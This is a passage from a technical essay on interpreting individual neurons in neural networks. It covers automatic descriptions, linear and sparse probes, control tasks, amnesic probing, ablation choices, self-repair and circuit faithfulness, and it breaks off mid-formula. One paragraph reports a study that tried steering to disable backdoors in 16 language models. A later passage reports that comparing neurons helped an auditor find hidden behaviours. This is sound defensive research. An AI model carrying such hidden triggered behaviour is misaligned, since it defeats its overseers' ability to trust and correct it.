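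A neuron's weak activations sometimes represent a different concept from its strong ones, rather than a less clear version of the same concept. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons that are very important for one concept respond to others, but that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. Counting only activations above a high cutoff would make such a neuron look monosemantic, because it would exclude the other concepts. The neuron could still be useful if the size of its activation were used to tell the concepts apart. For example, a value of 3 might indicate one concept and a value of 8 another.

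### From 2% to 90%

No single score connects the 2023 figure to the 2026 one, but Transluce's results let us break down part of the change. The average score rose from 0.15 for GPT-2 XL in 2023 to 0.61 for Llama 3.1 8B in 2024. The 2024 score falls to 0.38 when an ordinary model does the simulating, so about half of the rise depends on the trained simulator. Some of that half may be a real gain, if the ordinary simulator was bad at applying good descriptions, and some may come from patterns that a person would not recognise.

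The other half, from 0.15 to 0.38, combines better descriptions with a newer model and different text. Better descriptions clearly explain some of the increase, since the choice of description took one neuron's score from 0.01 to 0.86. The model also matters. *Sparse Transformer* used the same describer and test throughout, and scores still differed greatly depending on how the network worked. OpenAI also raised scores in 2023 by training models with different activation functions. Model size alone probably doesn't explain the increase, because OpenAI's method did worse on larger models.

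Even so, these improvements would not have brought Llama to 90% by the 2023 standard. If no score is below zero, an average of 0.61 means that at most 76% of the descriptions can reach 0.8, because 0.76 × 0.8 is about 0.61. With the ordinary simulator, the limit is 48%. The real shares are probably well below these limits, which assume that every other description scored zero. Agents in 2026 write better descriptions than the systems of 2024, and Qwen3-32B may have more readable neurons than Llama. But it is also much easier for a neuron to have one main job than to have a description that closely predicts its activations.

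The different definitions therefore probably account for the largest part of the gap between 2% and 90%. Better tools also account for a substantial part. The effect of newer models is the hardest to estimate, because researchers changed the models and the tools at the same time.

To separate the three, researchers could describe random neurons from both GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B twice, once with the 2023 procedure and once with the 2026 agents, using the same length limit for every description. The describer should also see which tokens each neuron makes more likely, as in EleutherAI's method for SAE features, so that a neuron that predicts "boat" is not mistaken for a mixture.

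One judge would then test all the descriptions on the same kinds of text: strong and weak activations, random passages, and near misses, which resemble the activating texts but don't activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues found that near misses matter in practice because anyone trying to change a model's behaviour has to know where a neuron does not apply. If the new agents made GPT-2 XL's neurons almost as predictable as Qwen's, the tools would explain most of the difference. If GPT-2 XL's neurons remained much less predictable, most of the difference would come from the models themselves. Scoring the same results with several cutoffs would show how much the findings depend on the definition.

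An audit of neurons' main jobs also needs to test whether the auditor sees a main job too readily. Researchers could create artificial neurons that each fire whenever either of two unrelated real neurons does, and mix them in with the real ones. If the auditor found one main job for most of the artificial neurons, the auditor's standard would be too loose to show that a real neuron has one.

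## What probes can and cannot show

Automatic descriptions start with a neuron and look for what it responds to, whereas a probe starts with a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Researchers label inputs for that property and train the probe to predict the labels from the network's activations. A good score shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

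### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to many layers of image classifiers to see how well each layer's activations separated the classes. With h for the activations, each probe computes

probabilities = softmax(W h + b)

For each class, W contains one row of weights and b contains one constant. Training adjusts W and b so that the probe gives the correct class a high probability, while the network's own weights stay fixed. This training problem is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. For a property with two values, the probe amounts to one direction and a threshold.

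In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' accuracy on new images rose steadily with depth:

| Position in the network | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Input | 1% |
| After block 1 | 6% |
| After block 7 | 24% |
| After block 13 | 49% |
| After block 16 (last) | 69% |

Probe accuracy fell only once from one layer to the next, by one percentage point. The network computes each layer from the one before, so later layers cannot contain more information about the image, but a linear classifier can read that information from them more easily. A probe can therefore fail at an early layer even when the information is present. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code. Both contain the same information, but a person could not interpret the code quickly enough to escape the lion.

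A probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In an untrained network, passing images of handwritten digits through layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. This is one reason to compare trained networks with untrained ones.

### Readable but ignored

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and everything after it depends only on their sum. The difference between them happens to track the tense of a verb:

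| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Difference (read by the probe) | Sum (used by later layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walks | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| walked | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| sings | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| sang | 2 | 5 | −3 | 7 |

A probe with weights (1, −1) and a threshold of zero gets the tense right every time from the activations of two neurons, which are (3, 1) for "walks" and (1, 3) for "walked". But later layers receive only the sum of the activations, which is 4 for both words, so tense cannot affect what they do. Replacing both activations with their average confirms this. Both words become (2, 2), so the probe can no longer tell the tenses apart, but the sum is still 4.

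The network uses both neurons. Setting neuron 1 to zero would lower the sum for "walks" from 4 to 1. So a probe can rely on neurons that affect the output and still read a property from them that the network doesn't use.

Real networks can contain information they no longer need. It may be left over from the input, an earlier layer may already have used it, or it may correlate with something the network does use.

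### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so it may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the network. For example, if the activations identify the word, a probe for parts of speech can memorize that "dog" is a noun and "the" is a determiner. It would then score well even if the network represented nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe could achieve like this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might count as an adverb throughout. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

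selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

They tested this on ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 parts of speech:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on real labels. The large hidden layer improves performance on those labels by 0.1 points but increases the capacity to memorise by more than 21 points. Dropout, the most popular method for keeping probes simple, did not reliably help.

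Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may have been more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have got its score by memorising. The control task differs from the real one in more than its random tags. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but has only one tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that ranked as the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. It questions the assumption that only the probe can account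 for success on random tags. That assumption is doubtful because random tags are easy to learn from activations that clearly identify each word.

Control tasks are still a standard safeguard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes them as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers now adapt them to whatever shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other link between states and labels.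 All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes therefore detected more than position, but a control with random labels cannot show whether the model itself uses that information.

### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, directly tested whether BERT uses a property by deleting it from the model's activations and checking whether the model still predicted words correctly. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed the directions it used, much as averaging the two neurons removed tense in the example above. Then they trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label.

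Removing many directions will damage a model whatever those directions represent, so the experiment included a control in which the same number of random directions were removed. BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed (of 768) | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
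| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT depends heavily on part-of-speech information. Probes can detect where phrases start and end almost as accurately as they detect detailed parts of speech, yet deleting the information about phrase boundaries did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how important a property was to the model, though six is a small sample.

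The result for phrases is less clear-cut than it looks in the table, because BERT could see the word it had to predict in this version of the test, so the task was mostly copying. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, BERT got 57.7% right. Deleting information about phrase starts lowered that by 0.8 points and deleting information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT therefore seems to make some use of phrase boundaries when it has to predict a hidden word.

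The number of directions bears on whether features have a single location. Each round removed one direction per label, so the 22 rounds needed for the 12 broad parts of speech removed 264 directions. After 21 rounds, a new linear probe could still find some part-of-speech information. Anyone who had stopped at the first probe would have found a direction for nouns and had no reason to suspect that so many others would also have worked. The test removes only what a linear probe can read, though, and it can also remove properties correlated with the intended one. To check whether it had done so, Elazar and colleagues gave the deleted labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered for most properties but not for grammatical relations, where they had removed 738 of the 768 directions.

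Researchers can also push activations along a direction instead of deleting it, which is called steering. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* on 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on. They built a probe direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models. Steering along it switched off the backdoors no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone worried about a backdoor would not know the trigger.

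### Probes restricted to a few neurons

An ordinary probe can put weight on every neuron in a layer, so its success is weak evidence about single neurons. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 predicts a property as well as one with k = 256, the property can be read from a single neuron.

Choosing which k neurons a probe should use is difficult because a layer of 8,192 neurons contains about 92 billion different sets of three. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the feature. For small k, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best set among these. For larger k, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained on those, and repeated this with fewer neurons each time.

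They applied the method to seven Pythia models of different sizes and to more than 100 features, including the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and facts about people such as their occupation. This study uses MLP neurons, unlike the BERT studies.

"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked in the early layers for neurons that respond to 21 compound words such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons seemed to distinguish a compound almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its two words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

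The summed activation of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Suppose each neuron has an activation of 3 on "social security" and up to 6 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. A threshold on any single neuron fails because some other phrase activates it more strongly. The sum is 9 for "social security" and at most 6 for anything else, so a threshold of 7 on the sum picks it out. This is superposition as the toy models describe it. Compound words suit superposition well because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so these features never occur together.

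Such neurons seem to conflict with Cammarata's view that the things sharing a neuron are related, since "prime factors" has no obvious connection to a covenant. The Pythia models are small and old by now, and better tools found a link for many of the Titanic neuron's odd firings. Still, I would look first in the early layers for exceptions to his account. Gurnee and colleagues also found that early neurons tend to combine large input weights with strongly negative constants, as their model of superposition predicts. This pattern is clearest in the first quarter of the layers.

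In the middle layers, some features seemed to have a dedicated neuron. These were mostly properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, being a US patent or being Go code. One neuron in the billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in Go but not in other programming languages. Setting such neurons to zero mainly hurt predictions on the matching kind of text, which is evidence that the model uses these features as well as that a probe can read them.

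Even these neurons didn't match the labels exactly. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons didn't fire on comments within code. Gurnee and colleagues stress that they could not prove that any neuron was monosemantic, since a rare second trigger might not appear in their samples.

### When a good score misleads

A probe on one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. But paper titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations in the data, and the rest were section titles. The comparison text consisted of random tokens, which rarely come from section titles, so few of these false alarms counted against the score. The dataset's label was too narrow, and "titles" would have described the neuron correctly.

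False positives and misses can show how a neuron differs from its label. A neuron that fires on nearly all passive verbs but also on other words may represent something broader, or several things. One that fires on only some passive verbs and little else may represent something narrower. Neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports in fact responded to almost any word about the sport. The exception was the hockey neuron, which seemed to respond to words about Canada.

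A probe may need several neurons to detect a feature even when there is no superposition. For example, a model might have one neuron for footballers, one for swimmers and so on, but none for athletes in general. A probe for "athlete" would then need all of these neurons, although each has a clear meaning. Researchers can recognise this case because only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. Superposition is harder to rule out when a feature combines independent properties. For "living female footballer", a model could use three neurons at once, for living people, for women and for football. A one-neuron probe would do badly and a three-neuron probe well, as in superposition.

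The results also depended on model size. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the pattern varied by feature. Some features gained a neuron of their own only in larger models, many changed little, and others seemed to split into more specific features. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for "capitals" would then need more neurons in the large model, even though each of those neurons is more specific.

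### Ranking neurons by their weights

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) proposed finding the neurons for a property with less computation, by training an ordinary probe and ranking the neurons by the size of their probe weights. Studies of this kind found that properties differ in how many neurons carry them. According to *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), information about verbs is spread over many neurons, while information about interjections is in only a few.

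A probe can give a large weight to a neuron that carries no information about the property on its own. Suppose neuron A's activation is the property plus some noise, and neuron B's is the same noise alone. The best probe computes A − B, which cancels the noise, so B's weight is as large as A's.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified two further problems. They ranked the 768 coordinates of multilingual BERT's hidden state for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender, using three methods. The first used the weights of a linear probe. The second added coordinates one at a time according to how much they helped a Gaussian probe, which assumes that activations follow bell curves. The third used no probe and compared the average activation for each label.

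Researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by how accurate the probe that produced it was on the top-ranked neurons. Antverg and Belinkov instead tested every ranking with both probes, across 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In about half of these, one probe did better with a random or deliberately reversed ranking than the other did with its own best ranking. A good probe can therefore reach high accuracy even with a bad ranking of neurons.

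The second problem is that the coordinates from which a probe best reads a property may not be the ones BERT uses. Researchers moved the top coordinates in each ranking towards their average values for another label and counted how often BERT kept the same word but changed the property, for instance from "makes" to "made". The ranking made without a probe was usually the best at finding coordinates that BERT used, even though it was usually the worst for reading. For English tense in layer 2, changing its top 30 coordinates changed the tense but kept the word in 38% of predictions. The Gaussian ranking needed 150 coordinates to reach 26%, although its probe was generally the more accurate of the two probes.

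These coordinates are not MLP neurons, but both problems can arise with MLP neurons too.

### Neurons as detectors without training

If a neuron already represents something useful, it should work as a detector without a trained probe. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap tested this on harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models without labelled examples, using the passages that activated each neuron most, its automatic description, and a readout of what its output vector contributes.

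The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The advantage over search suggests that the neurons respond to more than particular words. The gap with classifiers is hard to interpret, because a linear classifier can put all its weight on one neuron, so with enough data it should at least match the best single neuron in its layer. A classifier also learns what the people who labelled the data meant by "harmful". That category includes threats, bomb recipes and much else, so a model could have a neuron specific to each kind of harm but none for harm in general.

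Training a classifier on a selected group of neurons is a compromise between reading single neurons and probing all the activations. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) used the activations of a group of "safety neurons" to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be harmful. Features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still need to be compared with classifiers trained on raw activations. When Anthropic trained classifiers for text about biological weapons in 2024, SAE features had advantages in a few situations, but classifiers on the raw activations were a strong baseline and simpler to use.

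Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to steer models, by adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream. This changed the models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. An output vector may have worked better than the probe direction in *Ghost Hunt* because the model itself adds that vector to the stream, and later layers were trained with it there. But the two studies also steered different models towards different ends. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the vector, but not how much the neuron contributes in ordinary use, when its activation may be far smaller.

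A classifier must be trained on examples of a behaviour, so the main advantage of neurons may be that they can be studied before anyone knows which behaviour to look for. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

Training a k-sparse probe, which uses only k neurons, on the same harmful text would show why the neurons detect harm less accurately than the classifiers. If one neuron chosen using labels matched the full classifier, the agent would have picked the wrong neuron. If matching it took ten neurons, each for a recognisable kind of harm, the problem would be that the category combines several kinds of harm. If it took hundreds with no clear roles, that would be evidence that the model spreads the information over many neurons.

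## What happens when a single neuron is removed

A probe can detect a property in neurons' activations even if the network never uses that property. To find out what a network uses a neuron for, researchers replace the neuron's activation and see how the output changes. The answer depends heavily on the replacement value and on which outputs they measure.

### What to put in the neuron's place

Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a collection of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the neuron's activation on a different input, usually picked at random.

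Suppose a model has to judge statements, half of which are true. One neuron has an activation of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones. The rest of the network adds 1 to the score of a true statement and subtracts 1 from the score of a false one:

score = activation − 4 ± 1

The model answers "true" if the score is above zero.

| Neuron set to | Score of a true statement | Score of a false statement | Correct answers |
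|---|---|---|---|
| Its own value | 3 | −3 | 100% |
| Zero | −3 | −5 | 50% |
| Its mean, 4 | 1 | −1 | 100% |
| Its value on a random statement | 3 or −1 | 1 or −3 | 50% on average |

The neuron seems essential under zero ablation, because the model then calls every statement false, but dispensable under mean ablation. All three methods lower the average margin from 3 to 1, where the margin is how far the score lies on the correct side of zero. They agree on the margin because the score here is a plain sum, which is rare in real networks.

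Setting this neuron to zero does so much harm to the true statements because zero signals "false" more strongly than any false statement does. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that zero is rarely neutral in real language models either, since neurons specialised for a task rarely rest there. It also reports that resampling from the same task is a coin toss between leaving the neuron almost unchanged and giving it the opposite value.

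Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two kinds of damage from removing a component. Deletion is the loss of the information it carried, and spoofing is the harm done by the misleading value put in its place. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with the constant that harms the model least. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives something to someone, who must be John. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage from the standard methods was therefore spoofing, at least for whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

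Setting a neuron to its mean activation sometimes does more damage than setting it to zero. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, using convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The reason is probably that ReLU makes zero a common value, while a neuron may rarely take a value near its mean. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead.

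### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues wanted to know whether the neurons that look most meaningful are also the ones a network needs most. They measured class selectivity, which compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite class with its average on all the others:

selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A neuron that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

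Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time in three image classifiers. In a small dense network trained on handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective neurons did less damage. The early layers accounted for most of that result, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective neurons again mattered no more than others. They concluded that methods based on highly selective neurons may be misleading.

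"On the importance of single directions for generalization" compared networks that had learned general patterns with networks forced to memorise their training images because the labels had been shuffled. As more neurons were removed in random order, the memorising networks lost accuracy on their training images sooner. Among 200 networks trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood removal better than the five that did worst.

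They attribute this to memorising using more of a network's capacity, which makes a random removal more likely to affect something the network depends on. They describe this as greater reliance on "single directions", but the experiment removed many neurons cumulatively, so it does not show that a memorising network stores any particular fact in one neuron.

### Damage to particular classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They studied an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. One of the 256 neurons in its fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. Setting it to zero lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls,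 lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points.

For more than half the neurons in the fifth layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points, while no removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Each class makes up 1/365 of overall accuracy, so even a 50-point loss in one class lowers it by only 0.14 points.

Almost any change to a network with 365 classes will hurt its performance on at least one of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's axes at random and removed one rotated direction at a time. The worst-hit class generally suffered less than when they removed a real neuron, so picking the worst of many classes does not fully explain the damage from removing a neuron.

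They also confirmed Morcos and colleagues' finding that removing more selective neurons does less damage to overall accuracy. But removing these neurons did more damage to accuracy on the class they affected most, so a small effect on the average was not a good reason to stop studying selective neurons.

The concepts a neuron responds to also helped to predict which class its removal would hurt most. Zhou and colleagues scored each neuron against Network Dissection's labelled concepts and trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the scores. The classifier was right 39% of the time on neurons from networks that were not in its training data.

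Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, extended this to small groups of neurons in VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone hurt performance on that class, measured on the training images. They then removed the top-ranked neurons together and tested the network on new images without retraining it. The four most important neurons for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

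| Neurons removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) | Choosing among all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The middle column gives accuracy on a balanced test with two possible answers. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, an accuracy of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises only about 7%.

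Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing a class's 20 most important neurons reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Some drop was guaranteed because the 20 neurons were chosen for how much their removal lowered accuracy, but Zhou and colleagues had found that removing randomly chosen neurons had a negligible effect on a class's accuracy in AlexNet.

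Bau and colleagues also found that neurons important to many classes matched nameable concepts better than neurons important to one class or none. This makes sense if the neurons represent parts of a scene, since snow, for example, helps to identify other scenes besides ski resorts. So a neuron can be easy to interpret without being especially selective for any class.

### Training networks to be less selective

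Ablation shows what happens when a network loses a neuron that it was trained to have. It cannot show whether the network needed to learn such a neuron in the first place. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added class selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selective neurons, and a positive α rewards them. These are the results for ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on 200 classes of small images:

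| α | Average selectivity | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.12 | no significant difference from ordinary training |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| 5 | higher than in ordinary training | about 25% |

Moderately penalizing selectivity during training made the network more accurate, and even the smallest reward tested for selectivity made it less accurate. In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

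The penalty applies to single neurons, so the same selectivity could have moved to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where their selectivity hardly changed.

So image classifiers can work well without neurons that each respond mainly to one class. This is limited evidence against readable neurons, because a neuron can respond to a readable feature that many classes share. Suppose half of the 200 classes are animals, and a neuron has an activation of 8 on every animal and 0 on everything else. Its average activation is 8 on its top class and about 4 across the others, so its class selectivity is about 0.34. That is slightly below average for the ordinary network, although "animal" describes the neuron perfectly. The penalty discourages this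 neuron too, but the experiment did not test whether people could still interpret the neurons in the network trained with the penalty.

The results also concern networks trained under an unusual penalty. Even if a network could do without a bed neuron when training prevented one from forming, an ordinary network could still learn one and depend on it, as Zhou and colleagues' AlexNet did.

### Why removing a neuron may change little

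Leavitt and Morcos also objected to single-neuron ablation because removing one neuron may have little effect if several carry the same feature. Suppose a network answers "dog" when the combined activation of neurons A and B is above 3. In one version, both neurons have an activation of 4 whenever a snout is present. In the other, a snout normally activates A, and B becomes active only if A is silent.

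| Neurons removed | Total with two copies | Total with a main neuron and a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, the network still answers "dog" after losing either neuron and fails only after losing both. Anyone who removed the neurons one at a time and looked only at the answers would conclude that neither was involved. Measuring the total would reveal the two copies, because removing one lowers it from 8 to 4, but it would not reveal the backup. Activations would not reveal the backup either, since B is inactive in normal use.

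Removing neurons in pairs would expose both arrangements, but a large model has too many pairs to test them all. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes removing a main set of components first, then looking for others whose removal now does more damage. This method recovered the known backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

Later layers can also make up for a loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer with how much that logit fell. For layers in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the loss. If a layer had been adding 10 to the logit, removing it would lower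 the final logit by only about 3.

Later layers compensated for the removed layer in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLPs had also been lowering the top answer's logit, and they lowered it less once the layer that supported that answer was gone. Suppose one component adds 10 to the logit and a later one always subtracts 70% of whatever the first adds, for a net contribution of 3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 3 rather than 10. The network appears to have repaired itself, but the later component is following the same rule as before.

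Ahmad and colleagues argue that such constant opposition explains much of what researchers have called self-repair. In four language models, they varied the signal from the main neurons each model used to judge statements true or false. They then measured the responses of 81 later neurons and directions. The contributions of 68 changed roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. They acknowledge that this does not rule out backups that stay inactive until something else fails.

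Layers commonly oppose each other in ordinary use too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of open language models, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer just added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer sometimes supplied part of it. They tested whole layers, so this result doesn't show how often removing a single neuron triggers such a response.

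No later layer can compensate for the loss of a neuron in a classifier's last hidden layer. The network's answer may still stay the same if other neurons in that layer also support it.

### Large effects without a readable role

A neuron can also be essential without representing anything about the input. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer by dividing it by its overall size. Suppose the stream has three coordinates, and one neuron always adds 100 to the first:

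| | Stream | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron present | (100, 3, 4) | (1.73, 0.05, 0.07) |
| Neuron set to zero | (0, 3, 4) | (0, 1.04, 1.39) |

Removing the neuron makes the other two values reach the next layer 20 times larger than usual, which could badly disrupt all later computation. But the neuron has the same value on every input, so it carries no information about the input. Mean ablation would show this, because replacing the neuron's value with its mean would leave the network unchanged.

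Losing a very small part can disable a real model. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) disrupted a tiny set of neurons in a model with 72 billion parameters, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by up to 20 orders of magnitude. They count over 1.1 billion neurons, but the MLPs of a model that size have only a few million hidden values, so their "neurons" must include more than those values. When a model loses all its abilities at once, we learn very little about what the missing parts represented.

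Some models may not have such critical parts. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that certain single weights are critical in two OLMo models, but found that removing the largest weights had no effect in some other models.

### Predicting what should change

An ablation is better evidence that a neuron has an interpretable role when researchers predict which outputs will change and which will not. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) did this with a model that solves Sudoku puzzles. Some neurons in the final layer each appeared to make the model fill in one particular cell. The researchers took 1,000 positions with two cells that could each take only one digit, and replaced the activations of the neuron or neurons for the cell the model was about to fill with their mean values. The logit of the correct digit for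 that cell fell by 11.4, while the logit for the other cell rose by 0.66. General damage to the model would probably have lowered both logits.

Ahmad and colleagues found a similarly specific neuron in Llama 3 8B. The output vector of neuron 11065 in layer 18 promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". They tested the neuron on 532 pairs of statements that the model judged correctly, each with a true and a false version that differed by one fact. When they replaced the neuron's activation on one statement with its activation on the other, the model's margin in favour of the right answer shrank by 53%. In models from three other families, swapping the activations of two neurons together had an effect of about the same size.

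The neuron therefore has a large effect, of the kind we would expect from its output vector. But a swap both removes information and adds evidence for the wrong answer. If the margin changes in proportion to the activation, setting the neuron halfway between its two values would shrink the margin by only about a quarter. The remaining three quarters of the margin would come from elsewhere in the network, or from later components that compensate for the loss.

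## How many neurons a computation needs

Neuron 11065 may supply only about a quarter of Llama 3 8B's margin between true and false statements, and the rest would come from elsewhere in the network. Whether a researcher can understand the whole computation depends partly on how many neurons it uses. If a behaviour depends on 200 neurons with clear roles, a researcher can read 200 descriptions and work out how the neurons fit together. But one estimate for a 27-billion-parameter model is 286,000 neurons for a single token. Reading that many descriptions at one a minute would take more than two working years, so the computation would be too large to read even if every neuron had a clear role.

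### Keeping a circuit and removing it

A circuit is a set of neurons, and the connections between them, that together produce a behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do". Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other form of the verb, in this case "The athletes that the managers like". They used four kinds of sentence, with 300 pairs of each kind for finding a circuit and 40 more for testing it.

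To test a circuit C, they left its neurons alone and set all other neurons to their average activations. They then measured m, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. With M for the whole model and ∅ for the model with every neuron set to its average:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

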